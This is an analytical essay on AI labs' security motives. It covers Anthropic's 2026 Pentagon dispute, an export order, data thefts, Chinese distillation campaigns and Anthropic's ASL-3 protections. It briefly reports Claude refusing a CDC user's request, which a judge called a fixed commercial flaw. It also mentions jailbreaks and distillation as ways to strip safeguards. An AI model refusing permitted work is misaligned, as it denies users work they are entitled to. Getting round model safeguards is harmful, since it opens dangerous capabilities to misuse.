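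Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. According to DW, the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. It objected to letting a supplier decide which uses to allow, and in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

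Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

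Amodei refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported that he complained the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on either limit. His statement, which Jacobine (2026) reposted as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, still supported military work. He said he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. He had also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

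The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, the government had traditionally reserved the designation for foreign adversaries.

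OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that week that xAI had already signed an agreement and that Google was close to one. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March and challenged the other designation in Washington. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the Washington case, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the military's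 needs during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | It trains the model and could build unwanted restrictions into it |
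| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin relied partly on the government's own behaviour, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft, writing "I think we are very close here." Officials were soon discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws.

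The appeals judges gave more weight to Claude's refusals of government users' requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported their view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Judge Lin had described one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix.

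Neither ruling settles why Anthropic refused. Judge Lin was ruling on the government's motives rather than Anthropic's. The appeals judges said they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but only because intentions made no difference under the law.

The Pentagon's designation still stands because the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) put it. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The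 court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

Michael described Anthropic's terms more broadly on CNBC that day. According to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, he said the terms ruled out "weapons development" and "battlefield management applications". If that description was accurate, Anthropic was refusing much more military work than the two limits in the court record suggest.

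### What the refusal says about motive

Anthropic's wish for military business probably explains why it changed most of its restrictions, but it does not explain why it refused to change the rest. A company that put contracts first would have changed those too. Hegseth had told Amodei what would happen if Anthropic refused, so the company knew it was risking far more than a $200 million award.

There are some reasons to discount this evidence. Amodei may have expected Hegseth to back down because the two threats contradicted each other, one implying that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He may also have expected to win over customers and employees who disliked the Pentagon's demands. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Judge Lin answered that her injunction had protected the company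 from the worst effects.

The dispute is good evidence that winning defence contracts was not Anthropic's overriding motive in 2026. The Pentagon was offering to keep buying, and Anthropic could have signed with little loss beyond its two limits and some embarrassment. A company that mainly wanted contracts would have been reckless to risk them by refusing.

The refusal is weaker evidence about why the company campaigned for security from 2023 to 2025. The limits concerned what the military could do with Claude, not theft. A company could refuse on principle to help build autonomous weapons and still want strong lab security for purely commercial reasons. The refusal makes the contract explanation less likely, but it doesn't help us choose among the others.

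OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is very weak evidence of why it campaigned for stronger security. Accepting a large customer's terms is normal for a company that wants contracts, trusts the military or thinks its own safeguards are good enough. A developer that was very afraid of Chinese spies would also have no reason to refuse the Pentagon. The deal shows that OpenAI was willing to do military work, but not whether it would have campaigned for security without that work.

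### The June 2026 export order

The government acted against Anthropic again on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, three days earlier.

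Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although American citizens could in theory still have used them. The company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, and Froman noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who built and maintained the models were themselves foreigners.

RUSI reported that the government cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Digital Today, David Sacks said that trusted partners had shown how to get around the safeguards and that Anthropic had played this down. Froman mentioned two other theories, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission, and that the administration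 was simply continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over the Pentagon's demands.

After a G7 meeting that month, President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the government began working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. The Commerce Department later lifted the ban, and Anthropic restored the models. The company warned investors in its prospectus that something similar could happen again.

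Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on chips and certain model weights. The order went well beyond that, restricting people who used the models over the internet and never had the weights. Someone who persuades a government that AI is a security matter cannot control what the government does next. The RUSI piece raises the concern that capture could run in the opposite direction from Stigler's, with governments shaping what labs can sell because each lab has to negotiate alone.

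### Counting the warnings

Some technologists thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by talking so much about danger. The Financial Times tried to measure this by examining official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026 by Anthropic or Amodei, and by OpenAI or Sam Altman. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), about 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's.

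Digital Today gave the counts for three of the words:

| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 | 11 to 1 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 | 4 to 1 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 | 13 to 1 |

These counts and the overall rates imply that the newspaper had at least about 120,000 words from each company, which is enough to show that the companies talked differently. But counting words does not separate warnings from other uses of the same words. Anthropic spent much of the period fighting a designation called "supply chain *risk*", and it was launching a model for finding *vulnerabilities* in software. Unless the Financial Times removed such phrases, they would have raised Anthropic's score even though they were not warnings about AI.

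Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI takes up 88 pages of the court record and could by itself have raised the company's rate considerably. The figures come from 2026, after the main security campaign, so they don't show whether the gap was as wide in 2023. A cynical company could also use the word "risk" as often as a sincere one.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Altman took the cynical view in an April podcast interview, though he sells a competing product. He joked about Mythos, suggesting it was a surprising marketing strategy for a company to announce that it had built a bomb and was about to drop it on people. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of fearmongering and said after the export order that Amodei was reaping what he had sown.

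AI developers were warning about their own models before Anthropic existed. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and Jack Clark, then its policy director, warned that later versions might produce propaganda. The RUSI author thought that people who sincerely feared catastrophe and people who wanted to excite investors had long worked side by side in these companies. Clark has given similar warnings for seven years, which is consistent both with believing them and with having found that they worked.

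The June order does not prove that Anthropic's warnings were sincere, because the company may not have expected them to lead to a ban. It may have thought that talk of danger would bring it prestige, or mild rules that it could easily follow, and never imagined that Lutnick would order it to cut off its own employees. It is also uncertain whether the warnings caused the order. If the trouble started with the South Korean company, Anthropic might have lost access to its models regardless of how it had described them.

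The Pentagon dispute differs because Hegseth stated the penalty in advance. But he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and its limits on how its AI could be used. The company had not needed either to advertise a dangerous product, so the dispute is better evidence about contracts than about marketing.

Anthropic's actions after June are more useful evidence. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and the company's prospectus told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. By then Anthropic knew that its warnings could give officials a reason to restrict its products, or at least that many people thought so. A company that was only marketing would have had reason to tone down such warnings, especially while it was preparing to sell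 shares.

The prospectus is weaker evidence than the call for a slowdown. Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out. Anthropic had warned the public about catastrophe for years, so it could hardly have omitted that risk. The call for a slowdown was not legally necessary, and it invited regulation that could hurt sales.

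Still, the warnings do not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. If Amodei had guessed that investors would react this way, he could have kept up the warnings for publicity without expecting to lose much.

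## Trade secrets, theft and copying

A company would guard its models whether it feared catastrophe or only wanted to protect its trade secrets, but its priorities would differ. If it feared catastrophe, it would care most about what a terrorist or a hostile army could use, whereas if it only wanted to protect its trade secrets, it would care most about what a competitor could sell. We can therefore look at which assets the developers defended and which losses they told the public about.

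### Which thief wants what

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divided an AI company's secrets into the finished model and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. A terrorist group would want the model's weights, because it could run the model immediately and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A better training method would be useless to a group that couldn't afford the chips to apply it.

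A rival developer already has chips and engineers, so a better method would improve every model it built afterwards. Toner noted that researchers often take such methods with them when they change employers. An American rival might have less use for stolen weights, since the owner could recognise the model and sue. Anyone copying a model by distillation needs only its outputs, which every customer receives.

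| Asset | Who would gain most | How its loss could lead to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough chips who could not train such a model | Directly, if the model is dangerous |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rival developers, including those that work with a foreign state | Indirectly, because the rival must still train a dangerous model |
| Training data | Rival developers | Indirectly, for the same reason |
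| Chip and data-centre designs | Chip designers and cloud companies | Very indirectly, because the thief must also manufacture the chips |
| Outputs | Developers of cheaper models | Indirectly, by giving a less careful developer some dangerous abilities |

The developers gave weights priority from the beginning, which both explanations predict, since the weights are both the most valuable asset and the most dangerous. The 2023 White House commitments are slightly stronger evidence of a commercial motive, because they covered all unreleased weights, including those of harmless models, which a company that cared only about catastrophe could have guarded less carefully. But a developer often can't tell whether a model is dangerous until it has tested it, so even a company worried about catastrophe might protect all its weights at first.

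### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, its training data and method, and the hardware and computing power behind it. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more for the time being, though he expected that to change.

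Sutskever had no obvious reason to exaggerate the commercial motive, so he was probably telling the truth. The details OpenAI withheld would also have helped a competitor far more than a terrorist, who could not have paid to train another GPT-4. The safety reason makes sense if OpenAI was worried that other developers would catch up and cut corners on safety, but outsiders could not have distinguished that kind of secrecy from commercial secrecy.

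OpenAI did publish a long account of GPT-4's dangers with the report. Toner testified that the public mostly needs this kind of information, such as test results and a developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and that it overlaps very little with trade secrets. OpenAI could therefore publish its findings about risk without revealing much to competitors, so its openness is only weak evidence that it feared a catastrophe. Keeping those findings secret, however, would have been fairly good evidence that it didn't.

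### The break-in OpenAI kept quiet

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the break-in more than a year later, in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

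OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to two people familiar with the incident, the executives kept it from the public because the hacker had not taken any information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country, since as far as they knew the hacker was acting privately and had no links to another state. In July 2023, OpenAI signed the White House commitments.

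The executives may have been right about the hacker, but a company has few ways of finding out whom a hacker works for, and the FBI has many. If OpenAI's main fear had been that a foreign state would steal its technology, it should have wanted someone to check. A company anxious to protect its trade secrets might also have called the police, to stop the hacker from passing them on. A third concern, OpenAI's reputation with customers and investors, most easily explains its silence. That silence counts against the idea that fear of foreign spies drove the company's decisions in early 2023.

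Some employees saw the break-in as a warning about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to keep foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with his description of its security and had dealt with the break-in before he joined.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about an attack that failed. In October 2024, it announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent its staff emails with malware attached and that its defences had blocked them, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI may have treated this incident differently because of the suspected connection with China. But the announcement also made its security look good, three months after a Times report had cast doubt on it.

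Under Toner's classification, the 2023 hacker took algorithmic secrets. Their loss carried little immediate risk of catastrophe, and even the theft of a whole model might not have been catastrophic. In June 2024, the Times asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whether the company's latest technology could be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned it. She answered, "No, probably not," and called the idea that it might help a bad actor later "really speculative".

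By then, Anthropic had been campaigning for stronger security for almost a year. Given her answer, fear of catastrophe could explain the campaign only if the company was thinking about future models, as it had said in 2023. Planning ahead in this way is reasonable, because a lab has to start building strong defences before a dangerous model is ready. Her answer also counts slightly against the charge that the warnings were marketing, since a company trying to make its product sound powerful would have had reason to say yes.

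### Linwei Ding and Google's chips

US prosecutors presented the best-known theft of AI secrets as Chinese espionage. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claim that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, to make it seem he was at the office.

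In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In April, Toner cited the verdict as the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. But in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explained that the law required proof that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, and that Chhabria found too little evidence of this. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him.

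Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, although the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, and Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

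Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and a network card, and details of the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to Reuters, Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even if he had, a chip design is of little use without access to an advanced factory, and Toner pointed out that the Taiwanese company TSMC operates nearly all of those.

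The theft could have cost Google money and might eventually have helped China build more computing power, but it did not give anyone a dangerous model. The case shows that insiders do take AI secrets, which makes stronger security sensible whatever the motive for it. It is poor evidence of Google's motives, because the government brought the charges and Google says only that it cooperated.

### Suits between American companies

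xAI took its complaint about stolen secrets to court itself. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information with them, including source code. Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

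xAI tried again and lost for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets about its Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she reasoned, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

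Fear of catastrophe is a poor explanation for this lawsuit. The supposed beneficiary was another American frontier developer that could already build its own models, and xAI complained about losing a competitive advantage. The lawsuit fits the trade-secret explanation, under which a company would pursue a copier of any nationality. However, xAI did not sign the 2023 White House commitments, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the companies that led the campaign.

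Developers can also lose secrets through their suppliers. Toner testified that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. A competitor could probably use much of it to train advanced models, but would still have to train them.

None of these thieves is known to have obtained a frontier model's weights. Weights had leaked in the incidents at Meta and Mistral that RAND described, but OpenAI, Google and Mercor lost things that mainly help a competitor. This record fits the trade-secret explanation better than fear of catastrophe, but it is certainly incomplete. OpenAI's break-in stayed out of the news for more than a year, and a foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would try to hide the theft even from the model's owner.

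### The distillation disclosures of February 2026

By 2026 the developers' main public concern was the copying of their models' outputs. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs (Bloomberg, carried by NDTV). According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by routing requests through third parties, and that DeepSeek had also used unauthorised resellers.

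The same day, Google published a report about attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Google had seen such attempts increase over the previous year.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company said that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

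| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share | What it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use |

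That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

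These are Anthropic's own findings, though it said other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms. DeepSeek had been accused of this before. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, quoted the House committee's 2025 conclusion that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1.

### Safety, money and chips

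The companies argue that distillation is a safety risk because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI warned that this would make misuse easier in fields such as biology and chemistry. Anthropic said that foreign labs could put the unprotected abilities into military and surveillance systems, and that publishing the models would multiply the danger. Just Security cited research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safeguards.

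However, distillation can't copy a whole model. Toner said it can only speed up or skip some stages of training, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much it has helped Chinese developers. She doubted that it was their main advantage. A Chinese developer could also train a dangerous model without distillation and leave out the safeguards, so the safety argument depends on how much sooner distillation would let it build one.

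The three developers tried to copy what Anthropic called Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which were largely the ones its customers pay for. Anthropic did not accuse anyone of trying to copy knowledge about bioweapons, but the developers did try to copy coding ability, which is useful for hacking.

According to Just Security, American labs have a commercial interest in preventing copying because they spend billions on training and hope to earn the money back through subscriptions and paid access. That becomes harder if a competitor copies the abilities and gives them away. OpenAI's accusation of free-riding is the same complaint. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also warned in a White House memo that cheap copies would undermine the American market and that distillers could deliberately remove the security measures, according to ASIS International.

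The companies also had a legal reason to emphasise national security. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, and prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China. A developer that wanted only to protect its revenue would probably get more help by describing distillation as a threat to the country than by suing. The companies' talk of national security therefore does not show whether they were motivated more by security or by revenue.

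A commercial motive could also explain why the companies named only Chinese developers, since the victim of an American copier can sue more easily and has less need to publicise the problem. Anthropic said it was sharing technical clues about distillers with other AI labs. This also made commercial sense because the labs, though competitors, would all lose customers to cheap copies.

The disclosures came at a useful moment for supporters of export controls. In January the Trump administration had made it easier for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, by reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Anthropic said that distillation strengthened the argument for controls. It argued that people were wrong to treat Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on copying American models, and the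 copying itself required advanced chips.

Anthropic's claim about China's progress was stronger than Toner's, and it suited a policy the company already supported. Its figures do little to support the claim in DeepSeek's case, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. Distillation also lets a developer achieve more with the chips it has, so it weakens export controls even if the distiller needs some chips to do it. Anthropic had been asking for strict controls since well before the January decision, so the decision may have influenced when it published its findings but cannot explain its position. The link to chips is better evidence for the China explanation than for fear of catastrophe or trade secrets.

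### The charge of hypocrisy

Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". American labs had trained their models on text from the internet, often without permission, and authors and publishers were suing them over it. OpenAI was especially vulnerable to the charge because it wanted the government to protect its right to train on other people's copyrighted work, as its March 2025 submission shows.

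An article in Just Security replied that the two kinds of copying were different. The Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade deliberate restrictions, and China might put the results to military use, whereas copyright holders could sue American labs for infringement in American courts. The article also argued that the government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from China's army, whether or not the labs have behaved well.

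This is a good answer to the question of what the government should do, but it doesn't explain why the companies complained. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against OpenAI's complaint about free-riding than against either company's warnings about misuse. A company that trained on other people's books without paying is in a weak position to object when others copy its work without paying. But if copying is dangerous because it spreads hacking skills without safeguards, it is dangerous however the company treated authors.

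The rules the companies enforced fit the trade-secret explanation better. Toner said all three had found a breach of their terms of service because the distillers wanted to train competing models. She added that people largely accept distillation by academics if they are not trying to build a commercial competitor. If missing safeguards were the companies' only concern, it would matter more whether the new model was dangerous than whether it competed with theirs. A rule against competition could forbid a harmless program that sorts customer complaints, yet allow a university to distil a model's hacking skills.

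## How well the companies secured their own models

A company that feared a catastrophic theft of its models should spend money to prevent one before a law, a customer or a scandal forces it to. Outsiders rarely see how much a company spends on security, so they have to judge it by what it discloses, which attackers it claims it can stop, and whether it keeps its promises when they become inconvenient.

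### Scores on the White House promise

The fullest check on whether companies kept their 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

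Three of the indicators concern weight security: whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it met, and nothing if they were vague or missing. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

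The companies did worst on weight security of the eight commitments, averaging 17%, compared with 53% across all the indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The table shows the five that earned any points, along with Meta, which earned none.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Weight security | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | 83% |
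| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 80% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | 73% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% | 77% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% | 67% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% | 67% |

The 17% average counts Palantir as a zero. The researchers' detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default, because as far as they knew it did not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Several other signatories also hardly develop models, and the researchers thought it made little sense to ask such companies to guard weights. The average therefore makes the industry look worse than it was. Meta has less of an excuse, because the promise applied to each Llama model until Meta released its weights.

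A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and a detailed account might help a thief. Google said nothing about how it protected Gemini's weights during training, but given its experience of guarding data, it probably did protect them. Anthropic lost the point for limited access because it described access tools in its policy without saying that they covered weights. Under another indicator, the researchers credited it with requiring two people to approve sensitive access.

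The need for secrecy justifies only some of the low scores, though. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without revealing how the programme works, as Anthropic did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) later found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed some of their measures against the copying or leaking of weights. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security reasons for withholding other information.

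OpenAI and Anthropic, which campaigned hardest for lab security, shared the top score for it with Microsoft, which campaigned much less. A company could earn points by publishing a good description of its security, so a wish for good publicity would explain a high score just as well as fear of theft would. The gaps in what the companies published are better evidence of their motives. OpenAI suffered a break-in in early 2023 and promised an insider-threat programme that July, but 17 months later it had published no evidence of one.

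The commitments' wording made them easy to satisfy on paper. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Grant Fergusson of EPIC as saying the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". He also complained that outsiders had too little information to check.

### What Anthropic built in 2025

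In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safety and security measures. The policy defined ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security standard. The ASL numbers do not match RAND's security levels exactly.

Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the standard, but could not rule this out. The company was concerned that someone with a basic scientific education might use the model to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

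Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls. One enforced the temporary, two-person approvals that Anthropic had recommended to every lab in July 2023. Employees now also needed a physical security key to access the model weights.

Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that their large file size would slow a thief down. If, hypothetically, the weights took up two terabytes and only one gigabyte an hour could leave unnoticed, a thief would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, to copy them. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to tighten them. RAND had listed hardware limits of this kind as a measure for SL4.

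The policy had anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would need to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk, that the team had once consisted of two people working part-time. By the time of the talk, it had a few dozen members.

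No outside rule forced Anthropic to activate the standard, and it had published plans for many of the measures seven months earlier, in October 2024. The plans included fake model weights to bait intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. This is the best evidence in the developers' public records that a company adopted protections in advance.

However, the attackers Anthropic was preparing for were mostly ones that a purely commercial company would also worry about. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary disloyal employees, and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets at once without singling out Anthropic. These are close to the attackers RAND assigned to SL3. Ladish, who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, thought companies' existing incentives might get them to SL3, and some to SL4, because the weights are such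 valuable property. If he is right, the desire to protect trade secrets would explain most of the security Anthropic built. Business customers also commonly ask software suppliers for some of the security certifications Anthropic holds.

The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, although two months earlier the company had told the White House that model theft threatened the chip controls. Anthropic explained that it expected tests to confirm that its model would not greatly increase a state's ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is a homemade biological weapon, since a state with a weapons programme has its own scientists, but much less sense if the danger is China catching up in AI. Fear of terrorists therefore fits the design of the standard better than a hawkish China policy does, unless Anthropic left out Chinese spies simply because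 it could not stop them.

### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

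The revision made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic announced that it had complied. If preventing theft had been its highest priority, the company could have kept the old wording and delayed the release of Claude Opus 4, or released the model and admitted that its security fell short. Anthropic's reason for excluding states also doesn't apply to everyone the footnote excluded. A skilled employee with no government backing could sell the weights to a terrorist group, which is the kind of misuse the standard was supposed to prevent.

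In Anthropic's defence, stopping a clever and trusted employee is very hard, and a true narrow claim is more useful than a false broad one. When Anthropic activated the standard, its *Activating ASL3 protections* said the company would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The footnote is moderate evidence that Anthropic cared more about its launch date than about the last bit of security. It is not evidence that the company was indifferent to theft, because it had already paid for the other controls.

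### Promises that loosened in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that the old policy had led the company to develop stronger safeguards and that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible. The new version requires the company to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. An appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors.

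The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. Some of the four now made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

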